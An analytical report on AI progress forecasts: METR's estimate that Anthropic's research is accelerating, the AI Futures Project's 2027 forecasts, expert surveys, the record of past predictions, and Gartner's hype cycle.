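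Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4x. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores alone would be the better guide.

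Public data suggest that the speedup for the industry as a whole is closer to 1.4x, or lower. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was almost exactly on the trend that began in late 2024. Anthropic's unreleased models could still be ahead of that trend.

### Why METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, and was confident that a change in compute growth did not cause it. Anthropic did train its models with more compute, but its compute was already growing before October 2025, and only faster growth could make the slope steeper. This also weakens Todd's suggestion in May that Mythos was ahead of trend largely because of an unusually large training run, since that could explain one strong model but not a year of faster progress.

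Causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration at first. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez lists a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says they couldn't explain why the acceleration lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it called this substantially uncertain and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

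People were still doing the research, with AI as an assistant. METR's interviewees described only "signs of life" of AI making major contributions to model training by itself. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

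Cotra, who works at METR but neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, estimated how much uplift it would take to double progress. Her reasoning was similar to Redwood's, but she gave equal weight to labour and experiment compute, and first got 4x to 9x. She settled on about 10x because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the uplift required over time.

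Cotra's estimate is close to the 12x in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak evidence. She wrote that substantially more or less than 10x was plausible, and under Redwood's formula only about 5x is needed to double overall progress. If a 12x uplift meant that everyone worked 12 times as fast, the same formula would give overall progress of about 3x, the top of METR's range.

### The redactions and Anthropic's replies

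Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the AECI result but can't check why METR thinks AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR acknowledged this and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would let other researchers debate the 80% estimate but might not settle it.

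For now, the 80% is an expert opinion from people with unusual access. They had some reason to be careful with Anthropic, since Bot Mutiny notes that METR admitted it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. None of this shows that the estimate is biased in a particular direction. Anthropic also has mixed interests, because rapid progress might attract investors to its planned share sale but could also bring safety obligations into force.

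Those obligations come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. One threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2x, and Anthropic reportedly thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that report.

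In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. The estimate of 1.9x has an interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, so Anthropic could be above or below 2x.

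Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

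He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position relative to the policy. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (24 November 2026) cites a TechCrunch headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to AI that builds itself. Outsiders can't use such a warning to check METR's estimate.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

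Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's results to mean that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's two central numbers lead to roughly that figure. If AI causes 80% of the increase over the old rate, its contribution alone gives

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72.$$

Starting from METR's rounded 2x would give 1.8x.

The group had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. The new estimate was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

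| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
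| Keep only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The calculation based on uplift per point gives December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are right, and July if AI provided no meaningful speed-up until a year ago. Davidson's model gives its date only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

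The last method takes the AI Futures Model's many simulated futures and discards those that don't match the estimated acceleration. The remaining simulations are unusual. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions tended to have slower growth.

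All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The similar dates in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the methods use Anthropic's data from the same year. The group published the forecast quickly, warned that its modelling might contain errors, and hadn't worked out why its earlier model was wrong. A 2027 date is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but that estimate is uncertain, and converting it into research skill adds more uncertainty.

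### What the doubts would change

The table below applies several objections to METR's estimate one at a time. The last column uses Redwood's formula to convert AI's part of the acceleration into an uplift for researchers.

| Assumption | Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's slope, 80% due to AI | 1.9x | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| Only half due to AI | 1.9x | 1.45x | 2.6x |
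| All developers' models included | 1.4x | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| Anthropic's unreleased models left out | 1.7x | 1.56x | 3.0x |
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.7x |
| High end of METR's range | 3.0x | 2.60x | 9.3x |

Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more researchers and more chips for experiments, in which case AI accounts for less of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also need compute. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its old trend would have provided, Redwood's formula implies that overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. That would account for more than a quarter of the acceleration METR measured, whereas METR attributed only about a fifth to all causes other than AI. METR saw data on headcount and compute, so it may have a good answer to this objection, but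 outsiders can't check it. If the objection is right, the overall acceleration is still 1.9x, but AI's share of it is smaller.

Anthropic may have been catching up from a low base, having progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025 and then adopted methods that its competitors already had. The 1.4x figure for all developers fits this explanation, and using it would reduce the implied uplift to 2x, somewhat below Kwa's estimate from code volume. A company that is only catching up should slow down once it reaches the frontier. Anthropic held the record on Epoch AI's public index by June 2026, so if its next few models keep improving at the faster rate, catching up will become a poor explanation.

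AECI consists of tasks that software or another model can grade, and AP reported METR's concern that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much. That makes the 1.9x figure less relevant to research taste. If taste is still improving at the old rate, the progress in the AI Futures Project's straight-line forecast would take about 1.9 times as long, moving the forecast date from July–September 2027 to roughly February–June 2028. AECI could also understate progress, since METR noted that it had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Many of Anthropic's tests are close to saturation, which could hide further gains.

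Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7x. METR's figure was higher because METR also included new internal Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders can't test those models, and METR has not measured whether OpenAI or Google is accelerating in the same way. Once Anthropic releases the models, Epoch AI can score them on its public index, where the existing trend reaches 170 at the start of 2027. A score well above that trend would be the first public sign of the acceleration METR measured inside Anthropic.

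## Expert surveys, prediction platforms and the record of past forecasts

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depends heavily on data from one company. Larger groups of forecasters mostly give later dates, partly because they are forecasting harder milestones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the group's latest survey results. Metaculus combines forecasts, which anyone can submit. In November, Inc. Russia reported a new estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

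TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) is a convenient collection of forecasts from other industry figures. However, it gives the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047, so its paraphrases deserve some caution.

| Forecaster | Source | Made | Milestone | Forecast and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to 5x the cost | 2050, if most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |
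| Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2047, same condition |
| AI researchers | Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers | Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus users | Metaculus question list | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Metaculus question list | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
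| AI Futures Project | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| AI Futures Project | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, same condition |
| Shane Legg | Inc. Russia | Nov 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | TechBullion | By early 2026 | AGI | About ten years away |
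| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | TechBullion | Jan 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | TechBullion | By early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | TechBullion | Feb 2026 | Human level on most professional tasks | 12–18 months |
| Elon Musk, xAI | TechBullion | Jan 2026 | AGI | End of 2026, if xAI's infrastructure grows as planned |

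OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target, so it isn't in the table. When Sam Altman announced the target, he said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

### Why the dates differ

Metaculus forecasts for two definitions of general AI are about four years apart. The definition with the later forecast requires the system to assemble a model car, among other things, so it depends on robotics as well as software.

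When AGI is defined more loosely, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of respondents said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll was small, and some answers were odd, such as the nearly 6% who said that superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, already existed.

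The wording of the question can matter more than the definition. AI Impacts' latest survey gives 2042 as the date for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 69 years in the 2023 survey to 56, but people can still quote either one, depending on whether they want AI to sound close or distant.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the median is around 2057. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

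Panelists were also forecasting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will dispute it for years should give a later date. In 2025, the institute also asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, but it presented their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It corrected its report after readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error.

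People who work at leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. AI Impacts probably surveys too few company researchers, because the companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. It invited 19,874 people, and about 10% responded. Company researchers know more about unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake, so a survey with more of them wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

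Superforecasters gave the earlier date for AGI in the table, but in a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute they were more doubtful than experts about a sudden acceleration. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave a median chance of 8% that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, compared with 20% for AI forecasting experts. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. The pilot had only ten superforecasters and eight experts, so it is better evidence that the groups disagree than of how much they disagree.

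Publication delays also mean that surveys can be out of date as a measure of expert opinion by the time their results appear. Researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey in December 2024, when OpenAI had just released o1, but the results weren't published until September 2026. By then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 23 points. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, although its responses were more than two years old.

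A lot of disagreement remains when experts answer the same question at the same time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in experts' forecasts into two parts, each of which made up about half:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a person's forecast} + \text{variance between people's averages}.$$

If one expert's forecast centres on 2035 and another's on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, disagreement between the experts and their individual uncertainty contribute equally to the variance of the combined forecast. The average is 2050, which neither expert considers the best guess. Better definitions would make forecasts from different surveys easier to compare, but they wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement.

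### Predictions since the 1950s

In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967, Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

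Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied this record systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI from a database of 257 predictions about AI, and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after making their forecast. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether or not their dates had passed. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

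They explained the poor record by citing research on when experts can be trusted. Experts do well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, but people who forecast human-level AI had little opportunity for either.

But the record is one-sided, because until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. A 1970 forecast of human-level AI in 2080 would still be open today, even if it were about to arrive. Every settled forecast must therefore have failed, so we can't use the number of failures to predict whether the next one will fail.

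The record of past forecasts shows that brilliance and technical knowledge didn't protect Simon and Minsky from large errors, which is a good reason not to accept a date on a founder's authority. It also counts against some of the more cautious modern forecasts. AI Impacts' respondents predicted that machines would outdo people at every task in 18 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted AGI in 24 years. Both fall in Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years. This may be a coincidence, or people may choose "about twenty years" because it is near enough to be interesting and too far away to be tested.

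### Recent errors about measurable progress

Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue are a fairer test because they can turn out too early or too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it.

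Todd forecast faster progress than most, but he still expected AI to solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. For the same date, he expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have \$90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July.

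The largest errors may turn out to be in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed independent technical checks a week later, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not recognised it. If the proof stands, the median date was about 28 years too late.

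In 2022, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI did it in July 2025. Good forecasters should see a few of their 2.3% events happen, so one miss doesn't establish a systematic error, but the number of misses in the same direction suggests one.

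Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected benchmark scores as if equal progress always added the same number of percentage points. On the S-shaped curve used in Epoch's index, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Doubling the odds raises a score from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. A benchmark score can therefore barely move for years and then rise very quickly, even if capability improves at a steady pace.

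The Forecasting Research Institute's panel again seemed too cautious in spring 2026. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030, so they apparently expected an abrupt slowdown. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

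Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he considers that forecast correct. The forecasts that were too slow mainly concerned tests and AI companies' sales, so they provide little evidence about how quickly AI will change the rest of the economy.

Company leaders have erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and marked four as misses. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so the 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate of leaders' overall accuracy.

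Todd judges them less harshly, finding that things they promised in six months tended to happen in six to 18. The site grades predictions pass or fail, so one that comes true a few months late counts as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Still, if longer forecasts also take up to three times as long as promised, Suleyman's 12 to 18 months from February 2026 could mean any time from early 2027 to August 2030.

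### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has compared the pace of real events with the dated numerical predictions in *AI 2027*. If a level predicted for nine months after publication took twelve months to reach, the real pace was 75% of the predicted pace. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a figure of roughly 65%. By August, the project estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

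The higher figure doesn't prove that AI sped up between the two assessments, because in August the group dropped some predictions, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and changed how it graded research uplift. The group also graded its own predictions. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate recent forecasts, but he bases this on the group's own estimate of 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting \$38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around \$65 billion.

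The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects and heavily prioritise computing power by mid-2026, which the group concedes apparently hasn't happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would by then be secure against cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees, a standard the group thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has met. The group's biggest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey it used as a measure. It estimated that Chinese models would be about six months behind, close to the actual gap of roughly seven.

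The group also used the grade to forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. These dates imply that the scenario reaches that milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. The same arithmetic gives dates from February to September 2027 for the whole 70–90% range. This method assumes that a scenario that was roughly right about 2025 and 2026 will also be right about the much stranger events that follow.

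### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029; AGI: December 2030 | Automated Coder: early 2032; AGI: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 |
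| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

In the table, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The superhuman coder is a somewhat harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the delay in Lifland's forecast during 2025 was slightly larger than the difference between the dates.

In 2025, the group moved its dates later as it rebuilt its model and real progress fell behind the scenario. Isshiki attributes the delay to limits on power, data centres and chips, which the new model treated in more detail. The group itself put more emphasis on its lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding.

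In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. After seeing new time horizon results, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

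Measurements appear to account for about three quarters of Kokotajlo's revision, and his reaction to a single model for the rest. Going from 1.5 hours to three working years takes about 12 doublings, so shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six more months. This rough calculation ignores the upward bend in his forecast.

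### Updating or overreaction

Dates that move later and then earlier look unreliable, but a good forecaster's dates can do this. For any fixed event, such as an Automated Coder by 2030, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to give tomorrow:

$$P_{\text{today}} = E[P_{\text{tomorrow}}].$$

Anyone who expects to become more confident next month should already be more confident now. A proper forecast can therefore change often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. Forecasters who overreact tend to reverse their changes later, while those who react too slowly keep revising in the same direction.

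AI Impacts' surveys look more like a slow reaction. The median forecast for when machines will do every task better than humans was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists also changed their views little, at least on AI's overall impact. Nine months after their first forecasts, 74% of those who answered again were within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale. Todd's results suggest they should have changed their answers more.

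Lifland's dates fit overreaction better. He postponed his coding date by about two years and then returned to 2030 within four months. But the December change came with a new model and a slightly different milestone, and the April change followed several new measurements. A single reversal isn't enough to distinguish overreaction from bad luck. In August, Lifland wrote that his 2030 median from *AI 2027* looked more right than the December 2028 date his model had produced at the time. Three months later, he expected a harder milestone to be reached in 2027, before either date.

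The November revision was the most abrupt. In August, Brendan Halstead had given a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors all considered a Superhuman AI Researcher likely by the end of 2027. In August, the group had found that AI's uplift to research was well behind the scenario, whereas METR's report put the closely related acceleration of progress five months ahead of it. Either AI's contribution jumped in three months or at least one of those assessments was badly wrong.

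How far METR's report should have moved them depends on how much they trusted their model. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance that AI was already speeding up progress by at least 1.7x, about what Kokotajlo's model gave. Suppose also that METR would report a result this high 60% of the time if that was true, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, the forecaster should believe it with probability

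$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.60}{0.04 \times 0.60 + 0.96 \times 0.10} = 0.20.$$

A forecaster who had doubted the model and started at 15% would end at 51%. The percentages for METR's reliability are invented, but they show why a single surprising estimate shouldn't completely replace a confident earlier view. The AI Futures Project's simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November treat the estimate as correct, without weighing it against an earlier view. This objection applies less to the project's broader conclusion, which also draws on other evidence.

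Zvi argues that many people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility, and that many others needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right about the second group, part of their November revision made up for having updated too slowly before. The AI Futures Project is harder to place in that group because it had been tracking Anthropic's statements and had already brought its dates forward in April. The size of its members' November revision mostly reflects how much they trust METR's estimate, and the redactions keep outsiders from judging whether that trust is justified.

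## The hype cycle as a model of expectations

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier. Expectations of other technologies have swung just as widely. The best-known attempt to describe this pattern is the hype cycle, a model from Gartner, which sells technology research and advice to businesses.

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle curve in 1995. According to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), she later called it "really an observation we were seeing with technology". She explained that people expect too much of a technology, then lose faith when it proves harder than they thought. She said the backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple".

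### The five phases

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the phases in detail:

1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough, public demonstration or press release gets people talking, usually before anyone can buy a usable product. Gartner now calls this phase the innovation trigger.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The press speculates about the technology's effects, and small companies rush to sell expensive early versions.
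3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Some trials fail publicly, the press turns negative, and weaker sellers merge or close. The survivors keep improving their products.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** More businesses learn what the technology is good for, and later versions become easier to use.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology. At the start of the slope, the share is often well below 5%.

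In 2003 Gartner labelled the vertical axis of the hype cycle "visibility", but in the description published with *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a Chinese edition of its AI chart, it says that the axis measures expectations. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. A scandal, for example, makes a technology more visible while lowering what people expect of it.

Analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs on the curve. Early on, they rely mostly on the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to evidence of performance and adoption. They consider signs such as stock market activity, media citations and questions from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. A technology's position is therefore a judgement, and it can differ from one use to another. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought speech recognition might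 be on the slope in call centres but still in the trough on desktop computers.

### Do technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified fuel), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and proposed that it use an explicit mathematical model, which would let outsiders reproduce how Gartner places technologies on the curve.

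Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies with the company's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without adopting Gartner's whole curve.

Neither paper is a decisive test. Steinert worked on both, and the comparison with outside data covered only three technologies from one sector. News articles and searches also measure visibility better than expectations, so they fit Gartner's old axis better than its present one.

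The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition as almost mature, but it took decades longer to mature. According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), many technologies died, and the charts left out some major ones even as they were becoming mainstream. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". His review tests the analysts' choice of technologies as much as the curve, since a chart that leaves out a major technology can't show how expectations of it changed.

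*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work using Gartner's placements and the newspaper's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough don't rise again. If both figures cover the same technologies, and every recovery leads to widespread adoption, about half of these technologies enter the trough (0.2/0.4).

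Railways and the internet fit the curve well. Investors lost heavily, but the track and fibre-optic cables they had paid for remained useful. But cloud computing and solar power grew without a comparable bust, and carbon nanotubes haven't recovered since their boom ended.

The Economist's figure of six in ten may be too high because some technologies in the trough could still recover. AI is an example. In 2003, Linden and Fenn called it a "phoenix" technology, one that keeps cycling through enthusiasm and disillusionment, and The Economist noted that research interest in AI was still falling as late as 2020. Someone counting failures that year could easily have included AI.

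In an undated talk about AI, a Gartner speaker said that some technologies enter the trough and never come out, and that analysts regularly check whether this has happened. Linden and Fenn had already allowed for "fast-track" technologies, which skip the peak and the trough, and for technologies that become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

This reply makes the model more realistic but much less useful for prediction. If a technology can recover from the trough, die in it or skip it, a buyer can't use the model to predict which will happen. The timing is just as imprecise, since Linden and Fenn gave two to four years for fast technologies and up to two decades for slow ones. They also wrote that the model establishes the expectation that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, which is hard to reconcile with The Economist's estimate,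 even if the estimate is rough.

Linden and Fenn advised companies not to buy a technology just because others were excited about it, or ignore one just because it had disappointed people. This advice is sensible whether or not expectations follow a standard curve.

### Generative AI from peak to trough

Goldman (2024) writes in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that generative AI appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report as early as 2020. After ChatGPT's success, generative AI went straight to the peak of the cycle in 2023. According to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, by the software company Pragmatic Coders, Gartner noted at the time that the hype rested on cherry-picked examples.

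By August 2025, Gartner had moved generative AI into the trough. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reported that this was partly because companies had spent an average of about \$1.9 million on generative AI in the previous year, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. AI agents had replaced generative AI at the peak, according to TMCnet's *Gartner's 2025 AI Hype Cycle Marks Shift from Flash to Function*.

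Gartner (2026) gives no position for generative AI in its public summary of the October 2026 edition, but says that concerns have shifted from what models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money. That sounds more like the trough or the slope than the peak. A separate Gartner report from earlier in the year supports this reading. Gartner assessed 30 technologies related to generative AI and placed none of them on the plateau, according to Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today.

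According to the October summary, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expected companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. These forecasts are compatible, because a company that starts five projects and cancels two can still deploy the other three. The cancellations also don't imply that agents will stop improving, since a project can fail because it costs too much or lacks proper controls.

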